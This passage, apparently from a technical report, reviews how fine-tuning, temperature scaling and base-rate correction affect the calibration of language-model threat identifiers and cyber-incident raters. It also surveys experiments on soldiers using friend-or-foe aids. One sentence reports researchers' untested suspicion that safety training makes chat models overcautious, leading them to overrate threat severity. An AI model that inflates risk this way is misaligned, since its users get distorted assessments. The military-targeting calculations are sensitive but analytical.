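| 4 billion | Accuracy | 74.1% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| | ECE | 0.243 | 0.053 | 0.110 |
| 8 billion | Accuracy | 81.8% | 88.1% | 88.8% |
| | ECE | 0.173 | 0.039 | 0.107 |

GRPO gave higher accuracy than supervised fine-tuning, but its improvement in expected calibration error (ECE) is misleading. The smallest model trained with GRPO was wrong 12.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.122, the same ECE it would have if it stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its ECE fell only because it made fewer mistakes. Supervised fine-tuning did spread out the confidence figures, and most of the benefit carried over to a different set of prompts.

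The comparison is not quite even, because the GRPO models wrote out their reasoning before giving a label and the supervised models did not. Yaldiz and colleagues tested how the reasoning affected confidence by replacing a model's reasoning with reasoning from another example that led to the opposite label. The model switched to that label in 92% to 100% of cases and was still nearly certain of it. The label's probability therefore measures how clearly the reasoning points to the label, as with CrowdStrike's alert model, and is weak evidence of whether the label is right.

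This also limits how much reinforcement learning can help. The researchers sampled 64 responses to each question from the original models, and in at least 94% of responses the label had a probability above 0.99. Reinforcement learning strengthens responses that the model already produces, and hardly any of these were doubtful. To address this, the researchers trained the label separately, using an even split between the options as the target whenever the answer was wrong. For the smallest model, this reduced ECE from 0.122 to 0.087 and left accuracy at about 88%.

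Xie and colleagues, who also work at Amazon, trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same data, which covered seven tasks. The last column again shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

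The researchers say that GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable. Their figures only partly support this, because expected calibration error (ECE) fell slightly under both methods and only DPO lowered the area under the curve. The model had already been through reinforcement learning, so further rounds may have done little additional damage. The experiment provides much better evidence that supervised fine-tuning can repair the model's confidence afterwards.

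In a practical test, the model looked up documents whenever its confidence was below a cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the original model's lookup rate only from 25% to 31%, because most of its confidence scores were close to 0 or 1. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change raised the rate from 2% to 84%. If an agency used the original model and sent low-confidence identifications to a human reviewer, moving the cut-off would likewise barely change how many cases the reviewer saw.

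### Why some experiments find harm and others find repair

Supervised fine-tuning repaired calibration at Amazon but made GPT-4o's confidence worse on cyber threat reports. This is partly because the models that Xiao, Yaldiz and Xie fine-tuned were mostly very overconfident to begin with, so they had a lot of room to improve. Wang and colleagues mainly compared one kind of fine-tuning with another, so their standard fine-tuned model, with an ECE of 0.112, may still have been better calibrated than the model they started from.

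The amount of training also affects calibration, as the light and heavy versions show, and so does the form of the answer. In most of the experiments where fine-tuning repaired calibration, the model chose one label from a short list, so one probability covered the whole decision. When the answer is a name or code made of several tokens, the training loss doesn't correspond as simply to the chance of being right.

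Another likely factor is whether what a model learns in training applies to new cases. Training on new science questions helped Llama3-8B because it also raised the model's accuracy on the test questions. Knowing which software flaws one hacking group has exploited is almost no help in predicting which flaws another group has exploited. GPT-4o could therefore learn to write the codes for these flaws confidently without getting any better at choosing them, which would explain its ECE of 0.91 on that task even though nearly all the answers were new to it. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

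Fine-tuning probably has the best chance of improving a threat identifier's calibration when the model starts out overconfident, the list of labels is short, training is brief, and the examples resemble cases in the field. A developer who trains repeatedly on only a few hundred images of one missile launcher should expect calibration to get worse.

### Confidence that rises without better answers

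*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examined longer outputs. It fine-tuned six models on translation, question answering and mathematics, and tracked 12 ways of calculating confidence. The paper uses "calibration" to mean how well confidence ranks better answers above worse ones, which is closer to discrimination than to ECE. Fine-tuning worsened this ranking in 112 of the 216 combinations of model, task and confidence score, and improved it in the other 104. The paper concludes that developers cannot predict the direction of the change in advance.

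That even split may be an artefact of a sign error. Average token probability is high when a model is confident, while entropy is high when it is uncertain. In the published results, these two scores nearly always change by similar amounts in opposite directions, for example +0.626 and −0.638. This would happen if the researchers had entered entropy without reversing its sign, so that the same change counted once as an improvement and once as a deterioration. Several other scores show the same pattern. With token probability alone, the ranking improved in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task, and four of the five declines were in mathematics.

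The study also found that token probabilities tended to rise from one pass through the training data to the next, whether or not the answers improved. This finding doesn't depend on the sign. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, confidence rose on 52% of the answers to reading questions, and fewer than a third of those answers got better. Some were presumably right already and could not improve. But in one of the study's examples, a model went from a correct answer about lightning, with a confidence of 0.39, to a wrong one with a confidence of 0.70.

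Researchers found a small but statistically significant link, on some tasks, between a model's confidence and how similar the input is to its training data. This could be a serious problem for threat identification, because a harmless lorry that closely resembles the missile launchers in the training set would be a likely false positive, and the model would also be unusually sure of its answer.

### Models that reason before answering

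Reasoning can raise accuracy and still make confidence less reliable. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compared vision-language models with and without written reasoning. With reasoning, the probabilities the models assigned to their answers were less well calibrated in most settings, and in one case the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.047 to 0.200. But agreement between repeated answers, used as a measure of confidence, became better calibrated in all 16 comparisons. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that letting a model reason at greater length can raise its confidence faster than its accuracy, though the evidence comes from small models and questions designed to mislead them.

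Part of the difficulty is that a model's stated confidence means different things before and after it reasons. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence stated beforehand, which estimates whether the model is likely to solve the problem at all, from confidence stated afterwards, which estimates whether the particular answer it reached is right. The method trains the earlier estimate on the success rate over a group of attempts and the later one on whether the single answer was right.

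Several groups now train confidence as a separate skill. Ma and colleagues found that two methods that add a calibration term to the reward lowered accuracy. They show mathematically that, for an overconfident model, the weight changes that raise accuracy tend to conflict with those that improve calibration. They therefore have the model write a confidence figure after its answer, and reward the answer and the figure separately. On five mathematics tests, this reduced the average ECE of Qwen3-8B from 0.435 to 0.128, with accuracy about as high as with GRPO alone.

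This kind of reinforcement learning works poorly if the model nearly always states the same high confidence, because it then has few other values to try. Canale's alert model, which always stated 0.9, is an extreme case. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds a supervised step before reinforcement learning to teach the model to use a wider range of values. This improved calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) replaces the written percentage with a direct numerical readout from the model, which avoids the random variation of sampling a percentage as text.

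*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) found that, before training, the confidence models put into words was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After the researchers trained models to predict their own accuracy, the correlation was 0.73. Some of that increase may come from a change in how confidence was measured, because the later figure came from a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity.

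### Temperature scaling and its limit

The simplest way to correct confidence after training is temperature scaling. It divides the model's raw score for each possible answer by the same number T before the scores become probabilities. With two possible answers, this amounts to dividing the log-odds by T:

corrected log-odds = original log-odds ÷ T

A temperature (T) above 1 moves probabilities towards 50%, and a T below 1 moves them towards 0 or 100%. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on labelled cases that the model did not train on.

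Suppose a fine-tuned detector gives a 99% probability of "hostile" to 1,000 such objects, and 800 of them are hostile. The log-odds are 4.6 for 99% and 1.39 for 80%, so the best T is 4.6 ÷ 1.39, or about 3.3. The next table applies this T to five new objects.

| Object | Original probability | Original log-odds | Divided by 3.3 | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (hostile) | 99.9% | 6.91 | 2.09 | 89% |
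| B (harmless) | 99% | 4.60 | 1.39 | 80% |
| C (hostile) | 90% | 2.20 | 0.67 | 66% |
| D (harmless) | 60% | 0.41 | 0.12 | 53% |
| E (harmless) | 10% | −2.20 | −0.67 | 34% |

The corrected figures are far less extreme, but their order is the same. No value of T can put B below C, so an operator who wants to flag both hostile objects must still accept B as a false positive.

The same is true of any correction that preserves order, meaning that a higher original score always gets a higher corrected score. If the correction is also applied to a cut-off t, an object's corrected score is above the corrected cut-off exactly when its original score was above t. In the example, a cut-off of 95% before the correction and one of 71% after it both select A and B. Each cut-off on the old scale therefore has an equivalent on the new one that flags the same objects, with the same hit rate and false positive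 rate, so the ROC curve does not change. The area under it is 5/6 for these five objects before and after the correction, because the hostile object scores higher than the harmless one in five of the six possible pairs.

Correcting the scores without adjusting the cut-off can greatly change the system's behaviour. A rule to act at 95% would have covered A and B before the correction but would cover neither afterwards. An object would need an original probability of about 99.994% to reach 95% on the corrected scale. Commanders may want this if they chose 95% believing it was the actual probability of a threat. It will reduce false positives, but only by moving along the same ROC curve and missing more threats.

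With three or more possible answers, temperature scaling still leaves the top answer for each object unchanged, so accuracy does not change. It can slightly reorder objects by confidence, because the confidence in each top answer also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other answers. Some other corrections give a range of scores the same value, which removes points from the ROC curve and can make discrimination worse.

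Temperature scaling can work very well when miscalibration is the only problem. Guo and colleagues used it to reduce one image network's ECE from 0.165 to 0.013. It was less effective on the preference-trained Llama model, where it reduced ECE from 0.195 to 0.113, while light fine-tuning reduced it to 0.024. Temperature scaling also could not have produced the increase in area under the curve that Xie and colleagues reported, from 0.806 to 0.879, because the model had to get better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

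A temperature chosen on one kind of data can also be badly wrong for another. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on medical questions, chose the temperature on similar questions and then tested the model on general science. Temperature scaling raised its ECE on the science questions from 0.069 to 0.586. About 74% of the answers were right, so overconfidence alone could have produced an ECE of at most 0.26. The scaling must therefore have made the model severely underconfident.

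A change in the base rate calls for a different correction, which adds a constant to the log-odds instead of dividing them.

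## Fine-tuning and the base rate: the threat-level experiment

A model tends to adopt the mix of threats and harmless cases in its fine-tuning examples as its base rate. Developers often choose this mix for convenience, so it may be far from the mix in real use. In a Swedish experiment, models rated nearly every cyber incident as minor after training on one mix, but used the whole scale after training on another.

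### Rating 1,622 cyber incidents

Many security teams exchange records of cyber incidents through MISP, an open-source platform. A record may contain a short description, suspicious internet addresses and analysts' comments. An expert usually adds a threat level. Roughly, high means a confirmed and sophisticated attack, medium means credible but partial evidence, and low means weak evidence or ordinary malware. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Threat Level Determination*, Wang, Kurfalı and Iacovazzi (2025) tested whether language models could assign the same levels.

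The experiment started with 2,005 public records and excluded those that had no threat level or were too long for the models. Of the 1,622 that remained, 158 were labeled high, 358 medium and 1,106 low, so about 68% were low. The test set contained 486 of these records, in the same proportions. A false positive here is a low-threat incident that the model rates medium or high.

Before fine-tuning, the models greatly overrated severity. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, chose the right level for only 26.5% of the test incidents. Even if all its correct answers were for low incidents, it got 203 of the 332 low incidents wrong. The best of the ten models was right 32% of the time, while always answering "low" would be right 68% of the time. The researchers suspect that general safety training makes chat models overcautious, but they did not test this.

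They then fine-tuned models on the natural mix of 1,136 training incidents, 774 of them low. These models rated more than 90% of test cases low. Their accuracy looked good, but they missed many of the serious incidents. In a second attempt, the researchers trained on 111 incidents from each level, the number of high incidents in the training set.

### Macro-F1 and the results of balanced training

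The researchers' main measure was macro-F1, which gives every level the same weight however common it is. To calculate it, they first work out an F1 score for each level:

F1 = 2 × precision × hit rate ÷ (precision + hit rate)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for low, medium and high incidents. A program that always answers "low" has a hit rate of 100% and a precision of 68.3% on low incidents, so its F1 there is 0.81. Its F1 is zero for both medium and high, so its macro-F1 is 0.271.

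The next table compares models before fine-tuning and after training on equal numbers. The models read each incident as structured text.

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Macro-F1 before | Macro-F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.265 | 0.704 | 0.267 | 0.574 |
| Command-R+ (111B) | 0.317 | 0.698 | 0.313 | 0.554 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.315 | 0.675 | 0.277 | 0.520 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.208 | 0.669 | 0.213 | 0.501 |
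| Gemma-3-1B | 0.095 | 0.504 | 0.059 | 0.409 |
| Always "low" | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.271 | 0.271 |

The best model got 342 incidents right, ten more than the program that always answers "low", but a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The gain in macro-F1 is much more convincing. Guessing the three levels at random in their true proportions would score about 0.333 on average, the most that guessing without reading the incidents can achieve. None of the models reached this score before fine-tuning, and all five in the table passed it afterwards.

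It is less clear how much better the models became at telling serious incidents from minor ones. Macro-F1 also rises when fine-tuning corrects the threshold of a model that overrates the severity of every incident. The researchers did not measure the area under the ROC curve, which would have separated the two effects, and they did not measure calibration. They consider the fine-tuned models still too weak for practical use.

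The researchers also tested the models on incidents in JSON, a more cluttered data format. The scores for the two fine-tuned Gemma models on that test must contain an error. One entry lists an accuracy of 0.846 and a macro-F1 of 0.305. That accuracy means 411 correct answers, including at least 79 on medium or high incidents, which would put macro-F1 above 0.4.

### Why the natural mix produced so many "low" answers

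Wang and colleagues blame overfitting to the most common level. Weak evidence could have the same effect in a model that works correctly. The usual training loss rewards probabilities that take account of the base rate, and these models always gave their most probable answer. When an incident record contains little information about severity, the most probable level is nearly always "low".

The bell-curve model shows how weak the evidence would have to be. If medium and high incidents both count as serious, making up 32% of the total, and d′ is 0.6, the most accurate threshold labels 91% of incidents "low". It catches only 16% of the serious ones, with a false positive rate of 6%. After training on equal numbers of each level, favoring "low" would no longer improve accuracy, but the model would have no better evidence.

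Some models lean further towards the common class than the base rate justifies. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) tested TabPFN, a general model for data in tables. TabPFN was well calibrated when its examples were evenly split between classes, but it became more biased towards the majority class as the split became more uneven. Moving the threshold could correct much of this bias. The RISE models may have had both problems, and only comparing ROC curves after each kind of training could show how much each problem contributed.

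Research on detecting software vulnerabilities also finds that models miss more threats when threats are rare in training. In *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026), one model trained on the natural mix of vulnerable and safe code missed 56% of the vulnerable code. *Investigating Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2024) kept the training set at 25,000 samples and raised the vulnerable share in steps from 10% to 50%. Hit rate and F1 clearly improved once the share reached 30%. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Multi-Language Software Vulnerability Detection* (2025), balancing the data improved F1 for Python and Java but had mixed effects for JavaScript, where a third of the samples were already vulnerable.

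Finding passwords and keys left in code seems to be an exception. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned models on a set in which 15% of the samples were real secrets, and most scores were only 1 to 3% lower than after balanced training. The researchers credit the models' broad pretraining. A simpler explanation is that the task was easy. The best model scored about 97% after balanced training, which corresponds to a d′ of about 3.85. The table below shows the bell-curve model's predictions for an easy and a hard task, assuming training always sets the threshold that is most accurate for the training mix.

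| | Hard task (d′ = 1) | Easy task (d′ = 3.85) |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, trained on 50% threats | 69% | 97% |
| Hit rate, trained on 15% threats | 12% | 93% |
| False positive rate, trained on 50% threats | 31% | 3% |
| False positive rate, trained on 15% threats | 1.4% | 0.9% |

The training mix changes few answers when the evidence is strong, but can determine most of them when the evidence is weak. Accuracy on a balanced test of the easy task would fall by about one percentage point, consistent with the small drop in the secrets study.

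The threshold also depends on which general model is fine-tuned. Zibaeirad and Vieira fine-tuned three general models on five collections of code. Vulnerable samples made up 3% to 6% of four collections and 45% of the fifth. They found that a model's leaning towards "vulnerable" or "safe" depended more on the original general model than on the fine-tuning. A leaning acquired in training can also carry over to other tasks. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025), a model fine-tuned to detect toxic language answered "neutral" more often on product reviews than one fine-tuned on film reviews.

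Balancing the training data also removed most of the examples of minor incidents. The RISE researchers discarded 803 of their 1,136 training incidents, including 663 low-threat ones. Developers can instead keep every example and give the rare classes more weight in the training loss.

### Correcting the probability for a new base rate

A model trained on equal numbers of threats and harmless cases will overestimate the probability of a threat where threats are rare. If developers know the base rates in the training data and in deployment, they can correct the model's probabilities without retraining it.

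Let p be the probability of a threat that the model reports, and let π be the share of threats in the training data. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a threat are the prior odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio L, which measures how much more often this evidence comes from threats than from harmless cases. For a calibrated model:

p ÷ (1 − p) = L × π ÷ (1 − π)

In the field the share of threats is π′, and the correct probability p′ satisfies the same equation with the new share:

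p′ ÷ (1 − p′) = L × π′ ÷ (1 − π′)

Dividing the second equation by the first removes L, so nobody has to know its value:

new odds = reported odds × (prior odds in the field ÷ prior odds in training)

Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of threats and non-threats outputs a 90% probability of a threat, or odds of 9 to 1. The prior odds in training were 1 to 1. If one case in 1,000 is a threat in the field, the prior odds there are 1 to 999. The corrected odds are then 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. In log-odds, the correction subtracts 6.9 from every score.

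| Reported by a model trained on equal classes | 1 threat in 10 | 1 threat in 100 | 1 threat in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 50% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 91% | 50% |

With three or more classes, the developer multiplies each probability by the ratio of that class's new share to its old share, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. *Shift Happens* (2021) gives this general formula. If a RISE model trained on equally sized classes rated an incident 40% high, 30% medium and 30% low, adjusting for the true proportions of the test set would change the figures to 12% high, 21% medium and 66% low, making low the most probable level instead of high.

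Applying the correction to every incident should raise accuracy if the model's probabilities are good, but it could well lower macro-F1, which gives the 47 high-threat test incidents as much total weight as the 332 low-threat ones. A security team may have good reason to care more about the high-threat incidents. It can correct the probabilities first and then choose a low cut-off for raising an alarm. That way the cut-off accounts for the harm of a missed attack, and the probabilities stay calibrated.

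Often nobody knows the base rate in the field. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) credits Saerens and colleagues (2002) with a method that estimates it from unlabelled cases. The method starts with the share of threats in the training data as its estimate, corrects the model's probability for each case to match that estimate, and takes the average of the corrected probabilities as its new estimate. It repeats this until the estimate settles. The estimate is fragile when threats are very rare. If one case in 1,000 is a threat and the model overstates the risk of harmless cases by an average of half a percentage point, that error is five times the base rate.

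Iqbal and colleagues tried the method on Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026 that gives probabilities for a list of options. Jev has no known training mix for a user's task, so they used its average prediction on a sample of cases in place of one. When they changed the class frequencies, the correction lowered expected calibration error by 2.7 percentage points for financial sentiment and 1.8 for hate speech, and had no clear effect on three other tasks. Recalibration with labelled examples helped much more. The changes in frequency in their main tests were moderate, so the results are little evidence of how well the correction would work if a class went from one case in two to one in 1,000.

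### When the correction fails

The derivation assumes that L is the same in training and in the field. Both threats and harmless cases must look as they did in training, with only their proportions changed. Statisticians call this label shift or prior probability shift. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) relies on the same assumption to adjust a medical score from one group of patients to another.

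Choosing equal numbers at random from one collection, as the RISE researchers did, satisfies the assumption if the model is later used on incidents from the same source. A new sensor, snow or camouflage violates it. A poor choice of harmless training examples, such as SAMChat's civilian images from around cities, also violates it. If harmless objects in the field produce a certain reading ten times as often as those in training did, the true L is a tenth of what the model learned, and the correct probability in the earlier example is about 0.09%, not 0.9%.

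War is likely to change both the base rate and the appearance of each class. When an invasion begins, hostile vehicles become more common, but they may also be types missing from the training set, and civilians may start driving in convoys at night. Adjusting for the new base rate alone would therefore not correct the model's probabilities.

The correction also requires a model that is calibrated on the training mix. If an overconfident model outputs a probability of 99% for cases that are threats only 80% of the time on that mix, the formula turns 99% into 9% at a base rate of one threat in 1,000. The correct figure, starting from 80%, is 0.4%. Developers therefore have to fix the overconfidence before correcting for the base rate, for example by temperature scaling on cases with the training mix.

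### Two intrusions in a million records

Axelsson (1999) made a version of the base-rate argument about intrusion detectors, software that reads a computer network's activity logs and raises an alarm when it finds signs of a break-in. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* argued that false positives, more than missed attacks, limit what these detectors can do.

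The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), uses the example of a small installation with a few dozen users. Each day, the installation produces 1,000,000 log records and there are two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. About one record in 50,000 therefore belongs to an intrusion.

| Hit rate | False positive rate | Share of alarms that are real |
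|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Losing nearly a third of the hits hardly changes how far a security officer can trust an alarm, but a hundredfold increase in the false positive rate makes the alarms almost worthless. If every ten records count as one event, the bottom row amounts to about 100 false alarms a day, and Axelsson expected that at that rate nobody would care when the alarm went off. The frequencies are assumed, but the conclusion holds for any network in which ordinary activity vastly outnumbers attacks. Axelsson also predicted that the problem would grow, because faster computers would generate more records without a matching increase in intrusions.

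The same base-rate correction would apply to a fine-tuned detector. If a model trained on equal numbers of benign and malicious records gave one of these log records a 99.9% probability of being malicious, the corrected probability would be about 2%. The base rate was higher for the RISE models because experts had already picked out the incidents, and one in ten had a high threat level.

### Stating the base rate in the prompt

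An operator can also try to give a language model the base rate by writing in the prompt that only one object in 1,000 is hostile. This helps only if the model uses the figure correctly, which people often fail to do. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) cites a standard example in which only about 7% of women with a positive mammogram have cancer, but physicians often give a figure closer to the test's hit rate of 80%.

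Psychologists call this base-rate neglect. *CogBias* (2026), a study of cognitive biases in language models, cites earlier work in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. It also cites evidence that people and language models both do better with counts, such as "10 in 10,000", than with percentages.

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) measured the probability that models gave to heads when the prompt said a coin was biased. For models that had only been pretrained, this probability mostly stayed between 60% and 80%, whatever bias the prompt stated. The stated bias had more effect on models trained to follow instructions, especially when it was extreme.

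*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six open models before and after post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Each model judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. The prompt said that either 20% or 80% of the texts were by AI. Going from 20% to 80% raises the prior odds that a text is by AI from 1:4 to 4:1, so an ideal judge's odds for every text should rise 16-fold.

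| | Rise in the odds of "AI" |
|---|---|
| Ideal judge | 16-fold |
| Six models before post-training | 1.2-fold to 4-fold |
| Five of them after post-training | 39-fold to about 56,000-fold |
| The sixth, OLMo 3 Think, after post-training | 3.4-fold |

Before post-training, the models gave too little weight to the stated base rate, and afterwards most of them gave it far too much. The stated rate mainly moved the decision threshold and had only a small, inconsistent effect on d′, the measure of how well a model separates threats from non-threats. A detector that overreacted this much would dismiss nearly every threat when told that threats were rare.

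The size of the overreaction is uncertain. When Laubrock reworded the prompt to give the human share first, the increase for one Gemma model shrank from about 42,000-fold to 270-fold. The post-trained models also gave more extreme odds in general, which accounts for part of the increase. All six models had 12 billion parameters or fewer and were post-trained to be general assistants, so a model specialized on threat data might respond differently.

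A verbal description of the cases can influence a larger model too. In *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 322 published quiz cases for radiologists. With no context, the model included the correct diagnosis among its three suggestions in 64.9% of cases. This rose to 70.2% when the prompt explained that quizzes favour rare diseases, and fell to 59.9% when the prompt misleadingly described a primary care clinic. The model adjusted in the right direction, but the study gave no numerical base rate, so it cannot show whether the adjustment was the right size.

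Correcting for a known base rate takes a single multiplication, so software can apply the correction to the model's probability afterwards. The correction then doesn't depend on how a prompt is worded, but if the prompt also states the base rate, the system will count it twice.

Fine-tuning might also teach a model to combine prior information with evidence more accurately. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied models that recommended one of three flights after seeing a traveller's earlier choices. One model was trained on the flights that travellers chose, and another on the recommendations of a program that applied Bayes' rule to the same limited information. On new cases, the first model agreed with the program's recommendation 69% of the time and the second 84%. The second model's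 uncertainty also matched the program's more closely, with a correlation of 0.61 compared with 0.30.

Like the traveller's real choice, the label "hostile" or "harmless" gives the outcome but not how far the evidence available at the time supported it. A developer could instead train a threat identifier on probabilities calculated from the evidence and a stated base rate. This would require trustworthy likelihood ratios, which are hard to obtain for military targets, and Tsvilodub and colleagues did not test threats or rare events.

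## Experiments with friend-or-foe aids

Software can correct a model's probability for the base rate before anyone sees it. If an aid gives only a label, the human reviewer has to correct for the base rate. Psychologists have studied how well people do this, mostly by asking volunteers to find or shoot at targets on a screen with help from a simulated aid. In these experiments, good aids usually reduce friendly-fire errors. But people judge an aid's reliability badly, and telling them about its weaknesses helps only sometimes.

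### What "unknown" means on an interrogator

Engineers have built a small version of aircraft IFF for soldiers on foot. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a summary of Canadian defence research, describes its two parts: an interrogator on the rifle that sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet that decodes the query and replies. As with aircraft, a target that doesn't reply is not necessarily hostile, so the device can only report it as "unknown".

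Suppose the interrogator gets a reply from 80% of friends and from no enemies, and there are no civilians. If 50 of 100 contacts are friendly, the interrogator identifies 40 of them. The 60 unknowns are 50 enemies and 10 friends, so 83% of the unknowns are enemies. If 90 of the 100 are friendly, the interrogator identifies 72, and the 28 unknowns are 10 enemies and 18 friends. Only 36% of the unknowns are now enemies, although the interrogator works exactly as well as before.

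Enemies always produce "unknown" and friends do so 20% of the time, so the signal multiplies the odds of an enemy by five. A soldier who can also see the target should therefore need less visual evidence to fire than a soldier without the device. The threshold rule from signal detection theory gives the amount:

S = (share of friends ÷ share of enemies) × (share of friends that do not reply) × (stakes for a friend ÷ stakes for an enemy)

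S is the minimum likelihood ratio, enemy to friend, at which what the soldier sees justifies firing. With equal stakes, when half the contacts are friendly, an "unknown" response lowers S from 1 to 0.2, so the soldier should fire unless the target looks much more like a friend. When 90% are friendly, it lowers S from 9 to 1.8, so the soldier should hold fire unless the target looks clearly more like an enemy. If the target replies, nothing the soldier sees justifies firing, because enemies never reply.

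The next table shows the expected errors in 100 contacts for a soldier whose eyesight alone gives a d′ of 1.5, again with equal stakes.

| Contacts | How the soldier decides | S | Friends shot | Enemies missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 friends, 50 enemies | Eyesight alone | 1 | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| | Device and eyesight | 0.2 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| 90 friends, 10 enemies | Eyesight alone | 9 | 1.2 | 7.6 |
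| | Device and eyesight | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| | Same, with the threshold for 50 and 50 | 0.2 | 11.3 | 0.3 |
| | Fires at every unknown | 0 | 18 | 0 |

A soldier who trained where half the contacts were hostile, and kept the same threshold where only a tenth were, would shoot about five times as many friends as necessary. The table also shows that when 90% of contacts are friendly, even the best use of the device leads to slightly more friendly fire than eyesight alone, because a soldier without it would hardly ever fire. Commanders who don't want that increase could set S at about 3. The soldier would then shoot 1.2 friends, the same number as with eyesight alone, and miss 5 enemies instead of 7.6.

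People move their thresholds when circumstances change. In one experiment that Bryant summarizes, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether each soldier they met was a friend, a neutral or an enemy. The reservists reported more enemies when their instructions included a warning of a general threat. They did not identify significantly more of the real enemies, and the slight increase in their false positives was only marginally significant.

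In *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments* (Bryant and Smith, 2009), the experimenters sometimes gave friends or enemies features that normally belonged to the other side. This hardly affected how well people told the two apart, but it affected how readily they fired. People required much more evidence before firing when friends had uncertain features, which is the right adjustment under the theory if the aim is to protect friends. Bryant's earlier summary of the experiment had reported more shots at friends in that condition, but the full report found no effect on the false positive rate.

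### Too much trust and too little

Researchers call it misuse when people rely on an aid more than its accuracy justifies, and disuse when they rely on it less. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2001) measured both in *Predicting Misuse and Disuse of Combat Identification Systems*. They showed 91 students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, and asked whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. Some students worked alone, and others had an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. Misuse was more common than disuse at every level of reliability.

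These aids differed greatly in value. If an aid makes both kinds of error equally often, one that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds by 9, and one that is right 60% of the time by only 1.5. *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems* (Swanson, 2010) reviews evidence that people do worse with an aid than without one if it is right less than about 70% of the time. The students in this experiment had to find hidden people but did not have to tell friends from enemies, so a false positive meant reporting a soldier who was not there.

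In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, a Virginia Tech thesis, Kogler (2003) had twelve military police fire live ammunition from M16 rifles at pop-up targets. Each scenario had ten hostile and five friendly targets, which differed only in camouflage pattern. The soldiers wore goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light, and the identification aid on the rifle was right either 100% or 60% of the time.

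The aid's reliability strongly affected how many friendly targets the soldiers engaged (partial eta squared, a measure of effect size from 0 to 1, was 0.78). The goggles had a smaller effect (0.43). The two interacted, so the effect of the aid depended on how well the soldier could see. Neither significantly changed the number of hostile targets missed, and using the aid added no practical delay. But the experiment had only twelve shooters, so it could easily have failed to detect a moderate rise in missed threats.

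The mix of targets also matters. Two thirds of them were hostile, so the odds that a target was hostile were 2 to 1 before the soldier saw anything. A "friend" signal from an aid that was right 60% of the time, for friends and enemies alike, would lower those odds only to 1.33 to 1, so a soldier with no other information would still be right more often by firing. On a battlefield with few enemies, a target would probably be friendly even without the signal, and the signal would make that more likely.

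### Telling people how reliable an aid is

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, tested whether people use a rifle-mounted interrogator better if they know its reliability. Earlier researchers had often asked people how much they trusted an aid or counted how often they agreed with it, but frequent agreement is a mistake only if the aid is not reliable enough to justify it. Wang and colleagues instead compared the threshold each person used with the best threshold, which they calculated from the share of enemies, the payoffs and the aid's reliability, as in the interrogator example. People relied on the "unknown" signal too much if they fired too readily after it, and too little if they fired too rarely.

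Bryant reports that participants had trouble estimating the aid's reliability on their own. They trusted the aid more if they believed it was reliable, and relied on it more if they trusted it, but their beliefs about its reliability were only weakly related to their reliance on it. Their trust and reliance became more appropriate once the experimenters told them how reliable it was. A second experiment compared different ways of activating the aid and showing its answer. These differences affected trust but generally not reliance, so a questionnaire about trust may not reliably predict what people will do.

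Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson then tested ways to display the reliability. They showed it either as a graphic that dimmed and broke up as reliability fell or as a proportion, and placed it either within the identification signal or separately. People distinguished friends from enemies better with the fading graphic. They set more appropriate thresholds when one display combined the signal and its reliability, since they didn't have to divide their attention between the target and a separate reliability display.

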